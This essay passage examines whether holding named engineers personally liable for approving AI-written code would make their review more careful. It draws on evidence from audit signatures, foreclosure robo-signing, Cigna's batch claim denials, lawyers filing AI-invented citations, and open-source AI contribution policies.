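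A small effect is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the change in abnormal accruals, relative to companies that had already named their partner, runs from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. At a company with $100 million of assets, the rule could plausibly have removed up to $1.9 million of abnormal accruals or added up to $1.4 million. The largest plausible reduction is less than half the British estimate.

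The ninth measure did improve, with newly affected companies becoming quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings relative to good news. Even if the rule did nothing, nine independent measures would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The improvement appeared against both comparison groups, which makes luck less likely, but accounting researchers dispute whether the method measures what it is supposed to.

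Partners may also have responded most where the risk was greatest. Abnormal accruals fell at companies with weak internal controls and at those more likely to face lawsuits. But Cunningham and colleagues tested eleven characteristics of clients and auditors, and the results weren't consistent across measures, so this finding is tentative, though worth following up. Audit fees rose about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partner, but not relative to the other comparison groups.

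Cunningham and colleagues studied only the first year. A partner's public audit record grows over time, and she may worry more about it once it covers many companies and includes a scandal. Misstatements in company accounts also take more than two years, on average, to come to light, so the researchers had to use the predicted risk of misstatements instead of counting the ones that auditors missed.

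### Why a signature worked in Britain, if it did

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, originally wanted partners to sign too. In 2009 it suggested that "the act of signing itself" could make them feel more accountable, as it hoped having chief executives certify accounts had done. Accounting firms objected that naming partners in the audit report would expose them to lawsuits, including under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over false statements in share offerings. The regulator dropped the signature and settled for naming the partner in a separate form, which it believed shouldn't raise Section 11 liability, according to Subject to Inquiry's *PCAOB Adopts Audit Engagement Partner Disclosure* (2016).

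Dutch partners do sign, yet little seems to have changed in the Netherlands, so the missing signature may not explain the missing effect.

The best-known finding in the psychology of signing has also been discredited. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top rather than the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, reported that they couldn't replicate the result. A year later the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had apparently fabricated data from an experiment with a car insurer's customers in the original paper, and the journal retracted it. The研究 compared two places to sign, so the retraction is little evidence about whether a signature is better than none. But a bank shouldn't expect much from moving "I have reviewed this change" to the top of the approval screen.

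The law may explain the British result better. Britain's Companies Act 2006, which introduced the personal signature, provides that the partner who signs takes on no civil liability she wouldn't otherwise have had. This would have made it easier to isolate the effect of the name if the Act hadn't also made it a crime, from the same date, to knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report to be misleading. At about the same time, the Act allowed auditors to agree limits on their civil liability with the companies they audit, which might have made them less careful. If audits did improve, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the name.

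Another difference between the countries is that American partners already faced inspections, personal sanctions from the PCAOB and the threat of class actions, which Britain didn't allow. The accounting firms argued that their partners already felt accountable enough. The firms had an obvious interest in saying so, but the American results are consistent with their claim.

The overdraft engineer is under much less pressure than an American audit partner, so accountability has more room to improve her work. But her name is already in the approval log. If she knows that, the risk department's proposal would mainly change what she stands to lose.

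### When the stake changes and the name doesn't

Nineteenth-century marriage law provides an unusually good test of how financial risk affects people, separately from being named. An American husband had traditionally gained control of much of his wife's property, and his creditors could take it. The New England states then passed laws protecting the property of women who married afterwards. In an invented example, two bank managers each have $10,000 and each marry a woman with $20,000. If their banks fail and creditors pursue them, the one who married before the law could lose $30,000 and the one who married after it could lose $10,000, although they are equally well known in town as the man who runs the bank.

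Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks run by the two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880. Where managers had married after a law took effect, banks borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Managers didn't choose their wedding dates with a future banking crisis in mind, so this comparison is much better than one between managers who had chosen their own level of liability.

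Youth alone wouldn't explain why the effects were strongest among the managers whose liability had fallen most. Managers who married after the law were probably younger, and younger bankers may be more reckless, but age would produce this pattern only if combined with something else, such as a rich wife making a young banker bolder.

The less liable managers were slower to recognise losses, which is evidence against the fear that liability makes people hide their mistakes. A manager whose household would pay for a growing loss has a reason to deal with it early. An engineer who later discovers that she approved a bad change has that reason only if her penalty grows with the damage. If the penalty is a fixed fine or a ban, reporting the fault may trigger it without reducing it.

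These managers also differed from the engineer in what they could gain. They ran the banks and chose how much risk to take, so liability curbed an appetite for risk that she may not have. If she approves a bad change, she probably didn't see the fault, and fear of losing her savings wouldn't necessarily have helped her see it.

Auditors are more like her in this respect. British accounting firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships since 2001. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) gives the example of a firm with $50 million of its own that loses a $150 million lawsuit. In a traditional partnership, all the partners' private wealth is at risk for the remaining $100 million, whereas in a limited liability partnership only the negligent partner's private wealth is at risk.

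Switching to limited liability gives an audit partner less reason to check her colleagues' work or pay for staff training, because she can no longer lose her house over their mistakes. But a negligent partner now bears more of the burden of her own mistakes, so she has more reason to be careful on her own audits. Lennox and Li compared 38 firms that switched with firms that didn't, before and after the change, and found no significant net effect on any of three measures of audit quality.

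The two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may have been large. The firms chose whether to switch, and bigger firms with riskier clients were more likely to, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between bankers. Lennox and Li did find that firms took on riskier public companies after they switched. The protection seems to have affected which audits firms accepted more than how well they did them. A bank that wants safer code should therefore look at what it sends to its reviewers as well as how they review it.

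They contrast their result with research on Chinese auditors by Firth and colleagues, who found that unlimited partnerships formally objected to accounts more often than limited companies did. Negligent partners were still personally liable in a British limited liability partnership, but not in a Chinese audit company. Together with the New England result, this suggests that what matters is whether the decision-maker personally stands to lose something. The evidence is only suggestive, because China's institutions differ from Britain's in many other ways, and an auditor who objects more often isn't necessarily right more often.

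The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron fraud, makes the chief executive and finance director of each listed American company personally certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their accruals less after the Act but did more real earnings management, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These practices can hurt the business more than an optimistic accrual does, but they don't make the accounts false, so an executive can certify them with few qualms.

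The Act also created the PCAOB and new rules on internal controls, and the scandals had frightened people, so the certificates can't explain the whole shift. Still, the shift is what one would expect if people were avoiding the specific thing they could go to prison for. If a bank penalised engineers only for approving faulty *high-risk* changes, the people submitting code would have a reason to split a high-risk change into twenty pieces that each look harmless, and every engineer could approve her piece in good conscience.

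### Having to explain yourself

Psychologists have studied accountability without the threat of fines or prison, mostly by telling some experiment participants that they will have to justify their judgments. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability sometimes improves thinking, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse.

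Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their judgment than in how it turned out. In these conditions people look for flaws in their own reasoning because they can't tell which ones the audience will notice.

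If people who are held accountable know what their audience wants to hear, they can agree with it instead of thinking the question through. If they have already committed to a decision, they tend to put their effort into defending it, so accountability can produce a longer and more confident justification for the same mistake.

The engineer is accountable to at least two audiences. A regulator who might question her in five years wants accuracy, and she can't predict what he will ask. Her manager, whom she sees at work, wants the change live by Friday, and she knows it. She may also have seen the automated reviewer's approval before she opens the code. If she has half accepted it by then, she may respond to being accountable mostly by defending it. A bank could at least ask her to write down her concerns before it shows her the automated review.

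On this evidence, fault liability seems more likely than strict liability to make the named person think carefully. Under fault liability, the tribunal examines whether she took reasonable steps to reach her decision. Strict liability makes her answer for the outcome, and anxiety about outcomes can make people cling to a choice they have already made. Fault liability loses this advantage if the tribunal accepts a completed checklist as enough, because she then knows in advance what will satisfy it.

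Accountability also can't give people knowledge they lack. In the studies that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, it mostly corrected mistakes that people could have avoided by paying attention. Someone who doesn't know that small samples are unreliable won't learn this from expecting to be interviewed.

Sometimes the extra effort itself does harm. People tend to give a useful fact too little weight when it comes with several irrelevant ones, and accountable people can do this more because they try to take everything into account. An AI system can produce six pages explaining a four-line change, and a conscientious engineer who weighs all six may give too little weight to the one sentence that should have stopped her. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar research on auditors, in which more pressure led to more cautious judgments and more procedures, which cost more but weren't necessarily more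 effective.

### Accountability in front of a machine

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task in which a computer helped them monitor the instruments. Occasionally the computer missed something or gave advice that the instruments contradicted. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias than students who weren't accountable.

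This is encouraging for anyone who wants named reviewers but awkward for anyone who wants to fine them, because the students did better without any financial penalty. The researchers also found that the errors had different causes. Students missed events because their vigilance lapsed. They followed bad advice partly because they hadn't taken in the contrary evidence and partly because they believed the machine's judgment was better than their own. Accountability can make someone check the instruments again, but she may still trust the machine's judgment over her own.

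Professional airline pilots responded differently in an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, published in 1998. Telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who *felt* more accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the feeling made them careful, or perhaps careful people feel more accountable. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect of the instruction. But pilots already answer for their aircraft every working day, so, like American audit partners, they may have gained little from being reminded.

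Checking also took only seconds in these simulators, because a student who doubted the computer could look at an instrument on the same screen. The engineer who doubts four hundred lines of overdraft code may need an hour to check them. Having to explain herself might persuade her to do a check that takes seconds but not one that takes an hour.

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The company could measure the effect of accountability by repeating the test and telling a randomly chosen half of the testers that they will have to explain their approvals afterwards. With about 525 people in each half, a rise from 13.6% to 20% would usually be distinguishable from chance, though the accountable testers would still be approving four out of five dangerous commands.

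## What signatories do when the load is heavy and the machine is usually right

A fine can make the overdraft engineer read the code only if reading it is worth more to her than the time it takes. That depends partly on how often the AI system makes serious mistakes, so as the system improves, the fine gives her less reason to look for the mistakes that remain.

### What half an hour of review is worth

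Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *d* the chance that a review catches it, and *q* the chance that someone traces a missed fault to the engineer and punishes her. *S* is the cost of the sanction to her, and *c* is the cost of her time. Under strict liability, reviewing is worth her while when

*p* × *d* × *q* × *S* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in 200 is harmful and that a signatory who reads each change for half an hour catches half of the harmful ones. She is sanctioned for one in ten of the harmful changes she misses, each sanction costs her £200,000, and half an hour of her time is worth £50. Reading a change reduces her expected loss from sanctions by 1/200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × £200,000 = £50, so she breaks even.

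If the AI system improves until only one change in 2,000 is harmful, reading a change saves the signatory £5 on average. That pays for three minutes of her time, which is too little to check four hundred lines. But if a harmful change does £1 million of damage, half an hour's reading still prevents £250 of harm on average, five times what the reading costs. She skims the code because she faces only a fiftieth of the expected damage.

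The bank would have to raise the sanction until it cost her £2 million just to make the half-hour break even again, and she doesn't have that much. It could get the same effect without raising the sanction by tracing every missed fault, instead of one in ten, back to the person who approved it.

Planted faults work even better, because the bank always knows when she misses one. If one in every 200 changes contained a planted fault, the prospect of losing a £20,000 bonus for missing it would be enough to make the half-hour worthwhile.

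A signatory with thirty changes to approve in a four-hour morning has eight minutes for each, so spending half an hour on one leaves less time for the others. Her manager will notice a backlog long before anyone notices a fault she missed.

She also gets very little encouragement. If she spent half an hour carefully reading each of 1,000 changes from the better AI system, she would spend 500 hours and have a 78% chance of catching nothing harmful. After that, she would need unusual persistence to read the next change as carefully as the first.

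Under fault liability, her expected penalty for approving a change from the better system without looking is *p* × *q* × *S*, or £10. If a documented look is enough to clear her, it cuts that penalty to zero whether or not it finds anything, so *d* drops out of the calculation. Half an hour of reading and a three-minute skim each save her £10, provided that both leave the same note in the log. The reading costs her £50 and the skim costs £5, so she minimises her expected cost by skimming and writing the note.

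She would have more reason to read if a tribunal asked what the note was based on, as the Prudential Regulation Authority did with the assurances Carlos Abarca accepted. But the tribunal would struggle to establish what one engineer did in half an hour one morning.

This calculation assumes the engineer cares only about money. Most people also care about their customers and take some pride in their work, and in the experiments on accountability, some people checked more carefully even without a fine. The calculation can't predict how carefully she will read, but it does show how little the fine adds to her conscience as a reason to read carefully once the machine is usually right. It may even overstate the fine's effect, because a better AI system could leave faults that are harder to spot, which would lower *d* as well as *p*.

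### When a better machine makes a worse reviewer

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a similar problem from the employer's side. The employer can give a decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI system's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the person may learn something useful about the options if he makes the effort. He has little reason to make that effort if the AI system will decide anyway.

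An employer who wants that effort is therefore more likely to give the person the final decision, and may even invest less in making the AI system reliable. She is trying to avoid people falling "asleep at the wheel", as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) puts it.

This result is theoretical and doesn't show how much attention a bank's engineers will lose. Buying a worse coding system to keep them alert would usually be odd. If one change in 200 is harmful and the engineer catches half of those, 0.25% of all changes are harmful and still go live. With a system that makes a tenth as many harmful changes, the figure is 0.05%, even if the engineer approves everything unread.

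A small improvement could make things worse, though. If the share of harmful changes falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, but the engineer relaxes so much that she catches only 10% of them, then 0.27% of changes go live with a harmful fault, slightly more than before. The volume of changes matters too. The number entering Anthropic's main codebase each day rose about twelvefold between May and September 2026, so even a tenfold fall in the harmful share would have left more harmful changes a day than before.

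None of these numbers comes from watching real reviewers. Some evidence of what happens in practice comes from three groups who sign in their own names: bank employees who swore to the facts of foreclosures, doctors who signed insurance denials, and lawyers who file briefs in court.

### Four hundred documents a day

In some American states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. It usually submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of who owns the loan, whether the borrower is in default and how much the borrower owes. Judges often order the foreclosure based on this document without hearing a witness. Knowingly lying under oath is a crime, so in theory an employee who signs a false affidavit risks prosecution.

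Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled these documents at GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010 a borrower's lawyer questioned him under oath about how he worked (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). He signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, about 400 a day. For an affidavit, he compared the main figures with the company's computer system, looked at the borrower's name and signed. He didn't read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. He agreed that he didn't know whether what he was swearing to was true, apart from the balances and the due date.

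Stephan estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. Some were deeds and other papers that may have been quicker, but 400 documents in an eight-hour day allows an average of only 72 seconds each. Bank of America expected its staff to process up to 50 documents an hour, or one every 72 seconds, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*.

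Stephan's pay didn't depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company policy, so greed doesn't explain this very well. He also had little reason to expect to be questioned. He had been a signing officer for about two years and, at 6,000 documents a month, would have signed 144,000, yet this was his third deposition.

The documents were also usually right about the most important point. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) examined about 2,800 files from 14 companies that collected mortgage payments and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. A small number of foreclosures shouldn't have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or had legal protection as a member of the armed forces. Some companies got the amounts owed wrong, typically by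 less than $500, and nearly half of those errors hurt the borrower.

A signer who had checked every file properly would therefore have changed the outcome in few of them. The checks would still have been worthwhile, because wrongly losing a home is terrible for anyone. The agencies also cautioned that their sample was too small to estimate wrongful foreclosures reliably, and that they hadn't fully analysed borrowers' payment histories. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reports that government auditors at JPMorgan Chase found records of the amount owed in only four of 36 cases, and that the amount was wrong in three of the four. Four cases are too few to establish an error rate, but in the other 32, a conscientious signer might have had nothing to check the figure against.

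Each person in the process could assume that someone else had checked the documents. Stephan relied on outside lawyers to get them right, and his own staff didn't verify them. A Chase employee testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to the news organisation ProPublica. An EU Qualified Person would have to show that such reliance was well founded.

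The companies decided how much time the signers had. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS found that most of the companies had too few staff or had recently hired people with little experience, and criticised undue emphasis on output and deadlines. Wells Fargo cut the turnaround time for documents to one or two days, from between five and seven, according to National Mortgage News. In a sample of 21 Wells Fargo loans, the US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG, found that employees had signed affidavits for all 21 without verifying the facts.

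This eventually became expensive for the companies. Several halted foreclosures in late 2010, many had to refile documents, and regulators took enforcement action against all 14. But for years the arrangement suited everyone except the borrowers. Each affidavit stated that the signer knew the facts, so every signature recorded a check, whether or not anyone had made one. If the bank adds "I have reviewed this change and understand it" to the overdraft engineer's approval screen, every approval will likewise record a review, whether or not the engineer has done one.

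### Fifty denials in ten seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test that they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. The insurer therefore needs a professional's judgment before it can save money by denying the claim. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna had found a way to have doctors sign denials while exercising little judgment.

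Cigna's PXDX system compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for it. If the claim is for something not on the list, the software marks it for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

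One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken her about ten years of full-time work. Former employees said that the doctors didn't see patient records, so even a doctor who wanted to find wrongful denials had almost no information to identify them. In the calculation, *d* was close to zero before she started, and no sanction could have made the 1.2 seconds she spent on each claim more useful.

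Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. It declined to answer detailed questions. A former executive found the explanation hard to believe, because Cigna had been paying these claims before it introduced the system.

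Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PXDX, offered a different defence, that it cheaply identifies claims Cigna has a right to deny. His cost argument is serious, because processing an ordinary denial can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Carefully reviewing every $350 blood test might not be worth the money even to patients, whose premiums pay for it. Before PXDX, however, Cigna paid such claims without reviewing them. The software made it cheap to deny them without review, which the rule requiring a doctor was meant to prevent.

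The doctors had little to fear from a wrong denial. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. The test had found a deficiency, but a second company doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled both decisions seven months after the test, and Cigna paid the bill. A patient who appeals is trying to recover money, $350 in this case, rather than asking the state to revoke the doctor's licence. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members who went to court in 2023 accused the company of breaking California's insurance rules.

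It isn't clear how many of the denials were wrong. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported on a letter to Cigna from a member of Congress, who noted that about 80% of certain denials of a different kind, those of requests for approval before treatment, were reversed on appeal. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be far lower.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. This regularly reminded them of the consequences of working slowly, but they got no equivalent reminder about errors. A bank that ranks engineers by the number of changes they approve would be doing the same thing, even if it also threatened them with fines.

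### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Blaming the employer is harder when the signatory is a lawyer. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it says and can be fined or suspended. She can also refuse to sign, and many lawyers have considerable control over their workload. Checking that a cited case exists takes a few minutes in a legal database, and the opposing lawyer is also looking for mistakes, including citations to cases that don't exist. So *d* is high, *c* is low, and *q* should be far higher than it was for Stephan.

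Even so, lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The lawyers' cases are more relevant here because those lawyers had a professional licence at stake.

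The total rose from 129 around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder, to 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin himself listed 1,398 in early May 2026. The database grew by nearly three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in 2026, both before and after May. Growth this year therefore looks steady, although he may also be adding older decisions. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. In Britain, a separate count by the barrister Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

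Many of these lawyers received only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Courts have also ordered lawyers to take training, thrown out their briefs and reported them to the bar. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

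A typical fine may be too small to make checking worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one AI-assisted brief in 20 cites a nonexistent case, an hour's checking would catch it, and half of the missed ones lead to a $3,000 fine. The hour saves the lawyer $75 on average, less than many lawyers charge for fifteen minutes. If embarrassment and lost clients raise the cost of being caught to $20,000, the hour saves her $500 on average and is probably worth it. Many lawyers presumably check for that reason, and they never appear in the database.

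The lawyers who do appear may underestimate how often the tools are wrong. Specialist legal research tools gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools may have improved since the researchers tested them. But a lawyer whose last ten briefs caused no trouble could easily conclude that her tool was reliable, especially if nobody had checked those briefs.

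National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he proposed to file. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's costs.

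The lawyer's three rounds of AI review are worrying for the overdraft engineer, who also sees code that another machine has already passed. The lawyer wasn't overwhelmed by hundreds of filings a day, and by the second false citation he knew that a judge was watching. The threat of punishment led him to produce more paperwork but not to open a legal database. The judge found that he either knew the cases were unsound or deliberately avoided finding out, so he may not be typical of lawyers who make this mistake once.

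Another New York lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers under his signature that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. One paper still contained an AI tool's introduction to its "revised and more coherent version of the text". The court penalised him and his client in September 2025, but filings with invented cases continued into 2026.

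None of this shows how often liable lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings they make. If American lawyers made 100,000 such filings in 2026, the 361 known failures would be about one in 280 filings, or about one in 28,000 if they made 10 million, which would be an excellent record. The true number of failures is higher than 361, because judges and opposing parties miss some invented cases. The growth in the database could reflect more carelessness, more use of AI or more judges who know what to look for.

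Charlotin's database shows that people who are liable for errors don't reliably make even an easy check, and that those who handle the work after them can miss the errors too. In one Georgia case, a prosecutor and a judge both relied on false citations. In May 2026 the state's supreme court vacated the judge's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

One response is to ask for another promise. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule under which filings must include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. This may help lawyers who didn't realise they had to check. For the others, it adds a sentence to a document they were already responsible for, and they can sign it as easily as the foreclosure employees signed theirs.

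Courts could do more by checking the citations themselves. Charlotin has built an automated tool that looks for invented references, and a court that ran a similar tool on every filing would catch many of them within minutes. A lawyer who knew this would have good reason to run the same check first, even if the fine stayed at $3,000. The check works because a cited case can be looked up in the law reports. The bank has no equivalent list of correct overdraft code, so the engineer has to work out for herself whether the four hundred lines do what they should.

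## Can one person understand an AI-made change well enough to sign for it?

Several large software projects already require a human to put their name to AI-made changes. That person usually promises less than the risk department at the overdraft engineer's bank would want. Often, contributors certify that they had the right to submit the code, not that it works.

### What a signature on code certifies

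Each change to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and Android phones, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the submitter's name. By adding this line, the submitter agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which other projects such as OfflineIMAP have also adopted (*Developer's Certificate of Origin*). She certifies that she created the change or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence. She does not certify that the code works, so she can truthfully sign for faulty code if she had the right to submit it.

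The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy released with version 7.0 in 2026, forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". These duties go well beyond the certificate, but the line hasn't changed, so it doesn't record whether anyone carried them out.

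Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. They may also question a contributor until they are satisfied that she knows how the code works.

The penalty is therefore wasted work and some loss of reputation. It's mild, but unlike a fine, it comes before the code does any harm, and the maintainer only has to prove that the contributor can't explain the code, not that the code is faulty. The overdraft engineer would probably prepare more carefully for a colleague's questions that afternoon than for a tribunal five years later.

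It is unclear how often maintainers use these powers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for the policy, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it. Contributors are also supposed to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line, which lets maintainers check those changes more closely. In July 2026, Brauner's *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed shortening that line, and the accompanying message mentions at least one maintainer who removes it.

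The kernel has a separate "Reviewed-by" line for people who examine someone else's change. The reviewer states that she has carried out a technical review, that she has told the submitter about any problems and is satisfied with the response, and that she believes the change is worthwhile and free of serious *known* issues. She explicitly declines to guarantee that it will work. A careful reviewer who misses a fault has therefore kept her promise, and under fault liability she would also escape a penalty. A bank could reasonably copy this wording for its approval screen, though it would have to decide what counts as a technical review.

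LLVM, a project that makes tools for turning source code into runnable programs, is stricter about reading. Contributors must read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is "fully accountable" and must be able to answer questions about the code. DevClass reports that she must do this without going back to the AI system that wrote it. This is a good practical test because someone who skimmed the code can sign for it as easily as someone who studied it, but will struggle to explain, for example, what happens when two payments arrive at once.

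The same rule bans agents that submit code without a human's approval, but some people in the project still thought it too permissive. *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kant, 2025) says that QEMU, another open-source project, had a "much stricter" policy in December 2025, though it included a section on exceptions.

These projects rely heavily on goodwill and would soon lose contributors if they threatened them with fines. In practice, "fully accountable" means that other people can refuse a contributor's work and remember why. A bank could demand more accountability from its engineers because it pays them.

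### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026 Amazon seemed to have adopted a rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. The Decoder reported the rule, drawing on the Financial Times, after Amazon's shopping website had four serious failures in one week, including a six-hour one in which customers couldn't check out. The failures are described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

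Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The internal documents complicate this denial. As Roytburg describes them, an early version of a briefing for Amazon's weekly operations meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The executive in charge, Dave Treadwell, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean an extra approval, a slower rollout or something else. Outsiders can't tell whether the reported rule was a plan that Amazon dropped, a practice in one department or a misunderstanding.

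If Amazon's account of the incident is right, the reported rule wouldn't have prevented it. A senior engineer who approves AI-assisted code doesn't see advice that a colleague takes from an AI tool and acts on directly. Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake do more damage than it should have, which an approver can't fix when approving a change.

The press accounts don't describe what the senior engineer would have certified or what consequences she would have faced for a mistake. She would presumably spot faults better than a junior colleague, but she would also have more changes to review. If six junior engineers each sent her five changes a day, she would have thirty to approve on top of her own work.

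### What reviewers did when the changes tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of code changes proposed for the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

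The company roughly met its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from around 19% to 84%.

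The table below converts these percentages into rough numbers for every 100 pull requests the company handled before, which makes the change in the reviewers' work easier to see.

| What humans did | Before (of 100) | By April 2026 (of 310) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number per reviewer barely changed, with the median staying at about three a month. Silent approvals roughly tripled, and about nine times as many changes went in without any human looking at them. This looks more like a limit on attention than laziness, because reviewers had three times as much to review. The target also counted merged changes, so nobody got credit for rightly rejecting one.

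Some reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the change closely and had nothing to add because it was good.

The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. Engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the fortnight after merging an AI-authored change. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues argue, but they also point out that these measures miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability. A faulty change is reversed only after someone notices the fault, which could take a year if the overdraft code overcharged people by 40p a month.

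Human reviewers also scrutinized AI-made changes. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments after the target was announced and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The reviewers may have been warier of them, or the changes may have been harder to follow for reasons other than their length.

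None of this measures how many faults the reviewers caught. He and colleagues didn't plant any faults, and they timed how long each change waited, not how long anyone spent reading it. They cite research suggesting that the people who can check and debug AI output are still mostly experienced developers, which supports sending AI-made changes to senior staff. They also cite a finding that the extra output puts more of the maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers, which suggests that senior staff will run out of time. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate the automated reviewers that took over much of the work.

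A bank could learn more by testing its own engineers. It could plant the same faults in a few hundred AI-written changes and randomly assign each engineer to see the code alone, with the AI system's explanation, or with an automated reviewer's approval. If the explanation helps, engineers who see it should catch more faults in the same time. If it mostly reassures them, they will finish sooner and catch fewer. The bank should include some faults that the automated reviewer has missed, because those are the ones it needs a human to catch.

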